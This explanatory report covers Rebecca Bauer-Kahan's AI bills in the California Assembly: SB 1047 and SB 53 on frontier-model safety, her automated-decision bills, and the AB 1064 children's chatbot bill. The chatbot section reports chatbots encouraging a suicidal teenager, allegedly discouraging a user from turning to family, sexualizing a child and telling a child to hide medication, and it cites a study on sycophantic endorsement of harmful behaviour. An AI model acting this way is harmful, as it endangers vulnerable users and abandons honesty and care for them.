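# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AI bills in the California Assembly

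## Who is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and what can her committee do to an AI bill?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the 80-seat lower house of the state's legislature. She represents the 16th District, in the suburbs east of San Francisco Bay, and voters first elected her in 2018. The *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists her as chair, and she held the post through the 2025–26 session. Many of the state's bills on artificial intelligence (AI) must pass through that committee. She has also written AI bills on automated decisions about people, children's chatbots, copyrighted training data and AI auditors.

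She describes herself as a former regulatory lawyer, and her case for regulating AI is largely about liability and timing. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, publishes transcripts of her committee's hearings. In its transcript of the 18 June 2024 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, she observed that the law normally responds to harm only after it happens. She thought legislators should take the chance to act first when the harm could be catastrophic. Two years later she asked her colleagues to support HR 117, a resolution urging Congress to reform Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. She said technology was the only industry she could think of that can cause foreseeable harm and face no liability (CalMatters transcript, 23 June 2026). Carl DeMaio, a Republican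 on the committee, declined to support a resolution that did not spell out the reforms. She answered that it backed a specific bipartisan bill in Congress, which would end Section 230 after two years, forcing a negotiation.

Bauer-Kahan's recorded remarks on federal law at these hearings are narrower. When a business lobbyist warned in 2024 that California might clash with federal AI standards, she replied that she knew of no enforceable federal rule that the bill would conflict with. Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. At the 2026 hearing, her witness Julianna Arnold, whose daughter died after a predator approached her on Instagram, argued against preemption. Arnold said that blocking state laws before Congress had passed a decent one would leave families with nothing. Bauer-Kahan did not discuss that argument herself.

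### How a bill moves, and where it can stop

A bill starts in its author's house, as an Assembly Bill (AB) or a Senate Bill (SB). The house's Rules Committee sends it to one or more policy committees, which judge its content. To pass a policy committee, a bill needs votes from a majority of all the committee's members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) for 16 July shows that SB 435 failed with seven ayes, including Bauer-Kahan's, five noes, and three members not voting. The committee had 15 members, so the bill needed eight ayes.

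An author can also withdraw a bill before anyone votes. On 16 April 2026, Christopher Ward, a Democratic member of the committee, withdrew AB 2027, a bill on AI and workers' data. Bauer-Kahan announced the withdrawal that day, according to CalMatters' transcript.

Bills that would cost the state money go next to the house's appropriations committee. If the cost exceeds a set threshold, the committee puts the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills that it decides on a single day whether to release or hold. According to the legislative tracking service LegiPlex, one Senate bill entered the file on 19 May 2025 and left it four days later on a 5–1 vote. If the committee holds a bill, it stays on the file without such a vote, so no member has to go on record against it.

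After appropriations, a bill goes to the floor, where an ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the 40-seat Senate. An author who doesn't expect enough votes may decide not to call the bill up, and it then moves to the inactive file, a list of such bills. A bill that stalls in the first year of a two-year session becomes a two-year bill and may return in the second year, subject to deadlines. Every unfinished bill dies at the end of the second year.

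A bill that passes its first house goes through the same steps in the other. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018, on automated decisions, passed the Assembly on 2 June 2025. According to LegiPlex, the Senate Judiciary Committee received it on 11 June, postponed its hearing on 26 June and approved it with amendments on 15 July, by 11 votes to 2, but it still had to go through Senate Appropriations. If the second house changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes in a concurrence vote.

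The bill then goes to the governor. The governor has 30 days to sign or veto a bill passed in the last days of a session, and the bill becomes law if the governor does neither, as the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the Legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades. In practice a veto ends the bill, so bill authors bargain with the governor's staff.

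### What the chair controls

Much of a chair's influence comes before the hearing. The committee's staff, known as consultants, write an analysis of each bill that covers what it does, who supports and opposes it, and what the committee wants changed. They negotiate those changes with the author beforehand, and an author who agrees announces at the hearing that he or she accepts the committee's amendments. An author can refuse, but then has to find the votes without the chair's help.

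The chair also runs the agenda. CalMatters' transcript of 21 April 2026 opens with Bauer-Kahan announcing 24 bills for one hearing. Eight were on the consent calendar, which is for uncontested bills that members pass without debate. Five days earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2026) had listed 19 bills, on subjects from customer-service chatbots to municipal golf courses, and named three consultants on its masthead. Each side of a bill gets two witnesses, who have two minutes each. Everyone else in the room may state only their name, organization and position, and must put any argument in writing. Members can hardly study so many bills closely, which makes the staff analysis matter more.

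Some of the chair's powers are minor. CalMatters' transcript of 1 April 2025 shows Bauer-Kahan moving her own AB 1405, on AI auditors, to the front of the list to suit her schedule. She can also hold a roll call open while absent members come to the room. But she has only one vote, and SB 435 failed although she supported it.

### SB 1047: a stricter bill, and a veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, brought SB 1047 to the committee on 18 June 2024. The bill dealt with frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, and covered those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. That was about ten times the computing used for any model at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, assess the model before releasing it, and be able to shut it down. The requirements were meant to prevent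 "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure or serious crimes that a model commits on its own.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out committee staff's changes to the bill. The earlier text let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, had pointed out that developers would need to certify this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. Staff agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model then had to carry out the assessments.

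Other amendments also tightened the bill. Under the existing text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff looked up the verb in a dictionary, decided that it might require only an effort, and replaced it with a prohibition. They also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and treat the copy as exempt. The amendments made outside audits, previously optional, compulsory from 2028. A five-member board, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community, would supervise the new state office that accredited the auditors.

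One clear concession was that developers would have to build a shutdown capability only into models under their own control. This addressed programmers' fear of liability for copies that other people had downloaded.

Staff also worried about fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 computing operations to fine-tune them, nearly a third of the original threshold. But according to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). A leaked figure for GPT-4's training was 13 trillion tokens. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide gap. Their amendment let the new state office change the computing thresholds starting in 2027, but not the $100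 million floor.

The analysis is unusually partisan for a staff document, calling the amended bill a "strong framework" and its requirements "not onerous". Bauer-Kahan was a little less enthusiastic. Wiener kept describing the bill as light-touch, but she said she was not sure she would use that word and suggested "reasonable" instead. She argued that many of the companies opposing the bill already carried out risk assessments, and that the European Union's AI Act would require more of them. CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, replied that she had not had time to compare the two, but had heard that the bill went further than the EU in some respects.

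Daylami's complaint about the short notice was fair, and Bauer-Kahan apologized. Daylami acknowledged that the amendments made the bill more straightforward, but she still objected to what she called arbitrary thresholds, to shutdown requirements and above all to making developers liable for what others did with their models. The founder of a small San Diego weather-forecasting company said he built on big companies' models and would suffer if regulation held them back, though he acknowledged that the bill would not cover his own.

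Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, gave the most useful evidence on cost. He estimated that safety testing would take weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and a few million dollars, or at most a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. His estimate does not settle the question of liability, which the committee left to the Judiciary Committee. Wiener said he had rejected calls to go further by requiring state licenses and imposing strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it acted reasonably.

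The bill received five ayes on the first roll call, one short of a majority of the committee's 11 members. Bauer-Kahan left the roll open, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) gives the final count as 8–0, with the three Republicans not voting. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical study of what AI systems can do and how they are likely to develop. He then appointed a group of experts to write one.

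### SB 53: the audits go in and come out

The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote some of their recommendations into SB 53. He now wanted large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but the bill would not forbid any release. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the 16 July hearing, staff again asked for more. They proposed yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. They also added a revenue floor of $100 million to spare startups.

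Wiener accepted all of it. In CalMatters' transcript of 16 July 2025, Daylami said that nobody understood the technology better than its developers and that compulsory audits would merely create a "cottage industry". Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat on the committee, complained that she had about a week to absorb the material, including a 53-page analysis that she thought was a record. She had voted for SB 1047 in this committee but reminded Wiener that she had not supported it in the end. She wanted to see what this bill looked like when it reached the floor. The committee passed it 10–0, with five members not voting. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported Bauer-Kahan's defense that developers would define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them."

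The audit requirement stayed in the bill for seven weeks. On 5 September, after talks with the governor's office and others, Wiener accepted many floor amendments, which changed the bill so much that it had to return to Bauer-Kahan's committee under Assembly Rule 77.2. Her staff listed what the bill had lost in a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September. They now described the bill as "very light-touch", having called it "light-touch" in July.

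| | SB 1047 after committee, June 2024 | SB 53 after committee, July 2025 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Main size test, besides 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in training cost | $100 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
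| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost without labor, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July text had required companies to publish risk assessments of models used internally, but the amendments let them send those assessments confidentially to a state office instead. Other changes strengthened the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk had required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the amendments lowered the casualty threshold to 50. They also required frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a basic report on each model.

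The session was about to end, but the committee could still have stopped the bill or tried to restore the audits. It did neither, and approved the bill 12–1 in a 24-minute hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript of 11 September 2025. Bauer-Kahan praised the bill's protections for whistleblowers, who she thought would come forward where "nefarious actors" would not. She also praised CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that she expected to bring competition to a field few can afford to enter. She did not mention the audits. It is hard to blame her for letting them go, since Newsom had vetoed the last bill that contained them, but the episode shows that an amendment from her committee may not survive without the governor's support.

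Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of that month. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supported the bill, writing that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Three business groups, including CalChamber, wanted changes, and Assembly staff reproduced their letter in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Their best argument came from the governor's experts, who had cautioned against judging risk by a company's size because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. The groups also called a $1 million penalty too high for a possible paperwork error.

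Critics on the other side thought the Legislature had given away too much. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in the newsletter Transformer, described the audits as a way to check whether large developers kept their safety promises. Without them, the state has to rely on what companies publish, the incidents they report and employees willing to speak up. That seems the more serious of the two complaints, since the law's central requirement is that a company follow its own protocol.

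### Her other technology bills, and the position in December 2026

Bauer-Kahan's smaller technology bills have advanced more easily. AB 1008, which confirmed that California's consumer privacy law covers personal information held in AI systems, became law on 28 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 1008*. AB 56, which requires social media platforms to show users mental health warnings, cleared Senate Appropriations in the summer of 2025, according to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Bills Advance to Senate Floor*. Newsom signed it that October. In 2026 the Assembly voted 57 to 16 for AB 1577, which would require data centers to report their energy use to the state every month. It voted 72 to 0 for AB 1705, which would let women and girls take legal action against platforms that allow sexual images of them to spread without consent. Both bills then went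 to the Senate with 11 others, according to her office's *Bauer-Kahan Advances 13 Bills to the Senate*.

The 2025–26 session is over. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on its last day, 31 August, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them. While he was deciding, leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. A new Legislature convenes on 7 December 2026, and unfinished bills do not carry over. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints the committee chairs for the new session. Term limits bar Newsom from a third term, so the next governor, who takes office on 4 January 2027, will decide which of the new Legislature's bills to sign.

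## What would her automated-decision bills have required, and why did they fail?

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that turns data about a person into a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment. Landlords use such systems to screen tenants, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Since 2023 Bauer-Kahan has tried to make companies test this software for bias and tell people when it has affected them. The three bills she introduced to do this, AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018, all died.

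Much of the approach matches the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the Biden White House published in October 2022. Under the Blueprint, people should know when an automated system is making decisions about them, get an explanation of the result, and be able to turn to a human where appropriate. A 2025 Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*, describes the latest bill as an attempt to put some of those principles into law.

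### AB 331 and AB 2930

AB 331, Bauer-Kahan's 2023 bill, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee calls it substantially similar to AB 2930, which she introduced the next year.

AB 2930 covered developers, who build automated-decision systems, and deployers, who use them on people. It would have required an impact assessment before a system's first use and every year afterwards. An impact assessment is a documented test of whether a system works as intended and whether it treats people differently based on protected traits such as race or sex. Bauer-Kahan eventually narrowed the bill to employment, but it still went to the inactive file, and the Senate never voted on it.

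In AB 1018 she returned to the broader scope and widened the penalties. AB 2930 would have imposed up to $25,000 per violation for algorithmic discrimination only, but AB 1018 applied the same maximum to any breach, which could include a late notice. According to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), a collection of the bill's texts and official analyses, the business lobby CalChamber complained that the bill did not make clear what counted as one violation. The staff of Bauer-Kahan's own committee conceded that this might need clarifying.

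### AB 1018 in 2025

The bill would have regulated systems that make or help make a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affects the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of something important. The July 2025 text listed 16 areas, including jobs, housing, health care, elections, arbitration and internet access. Because the bill covered software that only assisted a human, a company could not have avoided it by having an employee make the final decision.

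The 3 July version was much stricter than anything that followed. Developers would have had to test a system before release, every year, and after any substantial change, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. A deployer whose system affected more than 6,000 people in three years would have needed its own audit. People could have opted out of the automated system before a decision, with exceptions for medical emergencies and some lenders.

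At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 15 July, Bauer-Kahan gave up the opt-out and the deployers' audits. She postponed the developers' audits until 2030, so that a market for auditors could form, and limited testing to once a year. She also let deployers post one general notice before decisions instead of writing to each person. CalChamber had asked for most of these changes but still opposed the bill. Committee staff seemed to regret the loss of the deployers' audits, which they said were removed "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight". The committee passed the amended bill, and Senate Appropriations approved it 5–2 on 29 August.

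More amendments on 5 September exempted generative AI not intended or advertised for consequential decisions, and cut the extra time for keeping records from ten years to five. They also required courts to weigh factors such as the seriousness of a violation and the defendant's wealth when setting a penalty.

A week later, in the last hours of the 2025 session, Bauer-Kahan held the bill back. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the industry's concerns helped stop it. According to LAist, she delayed it to allow more talks with Newsom and with more than 70 opponents. AB 1018 went to the inactive file on 13 September as a two-year bill.

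### What was left by August 2026

Bauer-Kahan revived the bill on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended, with amendments that removed the impact assessments and audits. On 28 August she amended it again to exempt state agencies and give smaller employers some relief.

| | Text of 5 September 2025 | Text of 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the developer | Before release and yearly | None |
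| Outside audit of the developer | From 2030 | None |
| Areas covered | 16 | 7 |
| Notice before a decision | General notice with details of the system and of people's rights | General notice; some details on request |
| Notice after a decision | Full explanation within 5 days | Short explanation within 30 days, for adverse outcomes only; details on request |
| Correction and appeal | After any covered decision | After adverse outcomes only, from deployers with more than 25 employees |
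| Enforcement | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, and Labor Commissioner for employment | Attorney General only, normally after 60 days to fix the problem |

An "adverse outcome" was a decision that denied or materially reduced an opportunity or service, or that gave someone materially worse terms than similar people received. That was a reasonable limit, since few people want an explanation of a decision in their favor. The maximum penalty stayed at $25,000 per violation. Neither text contained a private right of action, so individuals could not have sued under the bill. CalChamber had said it appreciated this omission.

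The seven remaining areas were employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits and insurance. Even in these areas, the bill had substantial exemptions. It did not apply to systems used only for advertising, cybersecurity or fraud detection, or to medical devices under federal oversight. Using a consumer credit score did not by itself trigger any duty. Hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, were largely exempt except when they made decisions about jobs or patients' financial assistance. For most treatment decisions, a hospital would have had to give its patients only the general notice.

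### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies to a company with 200 employees. The company runs her résumé through a vendor's scoring tool, the tool ranks her low, and a recruiter rejects her.

Under the September 2025 text, the vendor would have had to assess the tool before selling it, or by the end of 2026 if it was already on the market. The assessment would have covered the tool's accuracy and whether it was reasonably likely to affect some protected groups differently. If so, the vendor would have had to record whether the difference was necessary and whether it had considered alternatives. It would not have had to fix the problem, although other anti-discrimination laws would still have applied. The vendor would have given the employer a summary of the results but given the applicant nothing.

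The employer would have had to give the applicant a notice before the decision, possibly just a page on its website. The notice had to name the tool, list the personal characteristics it assessed, state whether a person would review the result, and explain her right to appeal. The employer would then normally have had to send her an individual explanation within five days of rejecting her. But the 5 September amendments excused employers from sending one when a system sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", a phrase the bill did not define. A tool that checked for a nursing license would presumably have qualified for this exemption. If the tool marked her down because her résumé did not resemble those of past hires, she could have argued that the exemption did not apply. Whether or not she was sent an explanation, she would have had 30 business days to correct wrong information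 and to appeal.

The August 2026 text would have given the job applicant much less protection. The vendor would have had to give the employer instructions and technical information, but would not have had to test anything. The employer would still have had to post a general notice, but the notice would no longer have had to mention appeals. If the résumé exception did not apply, the employer would have had 30 days to send the applicant a short description of the decision and the tool's part in it. She would have had to ask for the rest, including what the tool had measured, which factors had counted most and how to appeal, and the employer would have had 30 business days to reply.

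The applicant would have had 30 business days to appeal, apparently counted from the decision, so an employer that took all the time it was allowed could have waited until after the deadline to tell her how. If the résumé exception applied, nobody would have had to tell her that she could appeal.

Winning a correction or an appeal might not have helped a job applicant much either. If correcting her data would have changed the result, the employer would have had to fix the decision only "if feasible". The appeal provision had no such qualification, even though the job might already have gone to someone else, a difficulty Bauer-Kahan's committee staff had pointed out in 2025.

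### The sponsors' case and the opponents'

The sponsors of AB 1018 in 2025, meaning the outside groups that proposed or promoted it, were the service workers' union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action. Their coalition cited lending models that were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and a health care system that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The Senate Judiciary Committee added the case of Amazon, which trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

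These are good arguments for testing but weaker ones for sending notices, because this kind of bias shows up only when someone compares the results for many people. One rejected applicant could not have discovered Amazon's problem from her own letter. The August 2026 amendments therefore removed the testing requirement, the part of the bill that the sponsors' evidence supported best. The coalition's letter, which Senate staff reprinted on 30 August, still praised the bill for making companies test their tools. By then SEIU California was listed only as a supporter, no longer as a sponsor.

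CalChamber's strongest argument was that human decisions are often biased too, and that software at least leaves a record to inspect. It said businesses would go back to unaided human judgment if the law made software too risky to use. That is a fair point, but a record helps only if somebody examines it, and CalChamber opposed compulsory outside audits. It wanted companies to assess themselves, and it wanted every notice and appeal provision deleted. The final text instead kept the notices and appeals, which CalChamber had called unworkable, and dropped the assessments, which it had been willing to discuss.

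Lenders objected that a right to appeal would require a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry had not regularly used in nearly three decades. They also pointed out that federal law already makes creditors explain a denial. The 2026 text let creditors rely on those federal notices if they covered the same points. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained in August 2026 that the bill did not define "natural person". This objection is weak because "natural person" is the ordinary legal term for a human being.

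Public bodies worried about cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought local and state agencies might each have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterward. Some other estimates are hard to take seriously. The State Water Board feared the bill would cover its Excel workbooks, although the September 2025 amendments excluded spreadsheets by name. The corrections department said it used no automated decision systems but listed several risk-scoring tools that might count as such.

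More importantly, the estimates were out of date. They included the cost of opt-outs and audits, which had been dropped from the bill by August 2026, and of compliance by state agencies, which the final amendments removed from the bill. CalMatters' copy of the 30 August analysis shows that senators received the old figures anyway. The bill still covered counties, and Contra Costa and Ventura joined the opposition in the last week. The California Hospital Association remained opposed even though the bill exempted much of what hospitals do.

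### Did the bill duplicate existing rules?

CalChamber argued that discrimination by software was already illegal and wanted the Legislature to deal with the rules that state agencies were writing. California now has two relevant sets of regulations.

The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, overlap only slightly with AB 1018. They apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case, but the rules do not require employers to test or to tell applicants that software scored them.

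The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules overlap more with AB 1018. From January 2027, they require businesses to give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending or health care. Businesses must also explain the technology's role on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out, a right that AB 1018 no longer included. However, the rules apply only to for-profit companies above certain revenue or data thresholds, and only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If the recruiter in the example properly considered the score and could overrule it, the rules would not protect the applicant. AB 1018 would still have covered her, because its definition included systems that only assist human decisions.

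The claim of duplication is therefore mostly right for large companies that let software reject people on its own, but wrong for counties, nonprofits, smaller firms and tools that advise a human. The 2026 amendments cut the least duplicative part of the bill, a requirement that vendors test their products for unequal results, which neither set of rules includes.

### The last week of the session

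The Senate ordered AB 1018 to third reading, the stage at which it votes on a bill, on 30 August 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows no later action. The session ended the next day without a Senate vote, and there appears to be no published explanation for why the vote didn't happen.

Timing may have contributed. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the amendments of 28 August left only the last day for the Senate to pass the bill and the Assembly to concur. But the Legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills that day, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. The concessions had also won over few opponents. More than 80 organizations and public bodies still opposed the final version, which was far weaker than the one the Assembly had passed 50–16 in June 2025. Perhaps Bauer-Kahan lacked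 the votes in the Senate or expected a veto, but that is a guess.

### Senator McNerney's narrower bills

Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 covered only the workplace. It would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using an ADS, and would have let workers correct their data and appeal decisions. According to a client alert from the law firm Crowell, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), the bill passed both houses in 2025. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. The veto made AB 1018's prospects look worse, because by 2026 that bill consisted mainly of notice requirements.

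McNerney returned in February 2026 with SB 947, which covers only discipline and firing. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that it forbids employers to rely solely on an ADS for these decisions, which no other state does. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the output, and the employee must receive notice afterwards. It also forbids employers to use an ADS to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them.

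McNerney also made concessions. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions let workers sue, covered the "deactivation" of workers, and entitled them to a copy of 12 months of their data. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, drops deactivation, and entitles employees only to a description of the data. But McNerney kept the bill's central ban, unlike Bauer-Kahan, who had given up the testing central to hers.

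SB 947 also had strong political backing. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that union leaders had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support for any presidential run. He signed seven and vetoed two. He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, but AB 1018 never reached him.

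SB 947 is much narrower than even the final version of AB 1018. It protects only people who already have a job, and it does not cover hiring, promotion, pay or any decision outside work, such as whether to approve a rental application or an insurance claim. It places no duties on vendors of automated-decision systems, and its civil penalty is $500 per violation.

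## How did her vetoed chatbot bill for children lead to a law?

Bauer-Kahan's first bill on children and companion chatbots also failed, but a law followed within a year. A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with its user. Companies market some, such as Replika, as friends or romantic partners. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can fill the same role if it remembers its user and talks about feelings.

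Newsom vetoed her 2025 bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them. In September 2026, he signed SB 1119, which lets children use companion chatbots but regulates what the chatbots do and, by default, how long children spend on them.

### From a standards board to a single test

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was much broader when Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025. According to CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), she first proposed a state board to set risk levels for AI products that children were likely to use. Developers would have had to send the board an assessment of each product. She later dropped the board and targeted particular products and practices, including the use of children's personal information to train AI without consent. On 5 September, according to the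 California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), she cut the training restriction and the bill's whistleblower protections, so the bill then covered only companion chatbots.

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces the final text. An operator, meaning whoever makes a chatbot available to users, could not have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

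- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
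- putting engagement ahead of the guardrails against the other five harms

The bill defined a companion chatbot as a system that remembers past interactions to personalize new ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempted customer service bots and tools designed and marketed solely for research, efficiency or technical help.

Until 2027, the ban would have applied only if the operator actually knew a user was a child. After that, operators would have had to treat users as children unless they had reasonably determined otherwise. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, and a harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

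### The evidence of harm

The bill's supporters relied mainly on lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI persona. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reprints some of their messages. The persona objected when he wrote openly about killing himself, but encouraged him when he spoke only of "coming home" on his last night. The other main case concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

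By July 2026 Bauer-Kahan's committee staff had a longer list of cases in which someone had alleged that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes eight. Three of the eight users were adults, so the list is weaker evidence for a children's law than it looks. Staff also quoted a letter from 42 state attorneys general, who had collected reports from parents. In one report, a bot posing as a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a bot told a child to stop taking psychiatric medication and explained how to hide it.

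Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, said nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried them by May 2025 and more than half used them regularly. About a third of users reported bad experiences, such as discomfort with something the chatbot did. Committee staff later cited a Minnesota report in which only about half of teenagers used companion chatbots and 24% used them at least weekly. The surveys may have defined a companion differently. Common Sense Media also tested products including Meta AI and Character.AI and said they "easily" produced sexual content and dangerous advice, but in its letter to legislators it did not say how many conversations it had tried or how many had produced such responses.

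The evidence was better on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Staff cited a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which was not specifically about children. It found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often on average than crowdsourced human answers did, and that a single sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel.

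None of this measures how often companion chatbots harm children. Staff also quoted researchers who found that many users value the comfort and constant availability of chatbots, which often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them. But so many teenagers use chatbots that even rare failures could affect a lot of them.

### The industry's objections and the veto

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, campaigned against AB 1064 as a disguised ban. In a letter, the coalition wrote that the bill "BREAKS" general-purpose AI and "BANS" access for anyone under 18. It argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot would cover ordinary assistants, and that companies facing lawsuits would shut out minors, who would lose tutors and translation tools.

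The coalition said a model could break the law by giving weight-loss tips to a child with an undisclosed eating disorder, though ordinary health information is not obviously encouragement of disordered eating. Its example of a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real was stronger. A chatbot that said yes would have put the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy, which the bill's fifth item covered even if no harm resulted.

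The bill still passed, by 31–6 in the Senate and 60–8 in the Assembly's final vote. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, as F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025) records. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but said its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill in 2026.

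The bill's wording partly supports him. Developers can make harmful answers rare, but they cannot show that a language model is incapable of producing one. AB 1064 made no exception for developers who took reasonable precautions. Read literally, it would have kept almost every companion chatbot away from children.

The bill would not have banned chatbots in general. A company could have offered minors a version without memory or unprompted emotional questions, which would have fallen outside the definition. But if the model ever asked such a question, the company would have risked a penalty of $25,000 per violation. Some companies might well have excluded minors to be safe, so Newsom's fear was plausible. His argument about preparing young people for a future with AI, though, is a better reason to give them homework tools than simulated romantic partners.

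Both houses had passed the bill with enough votes to override a veto, but the Assembly removed the veto from its agenda on 22 January 2026.

### SB 243, the bill Newsom signed instead

In his veto message, Newsom pointed to a chatbot bill he had just signed, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from the San Diego area. It took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 243 imposes much lighter duties than AB 1064 would have, though its definition of a companion chatbot is arguably wider, because a system need only be *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship.

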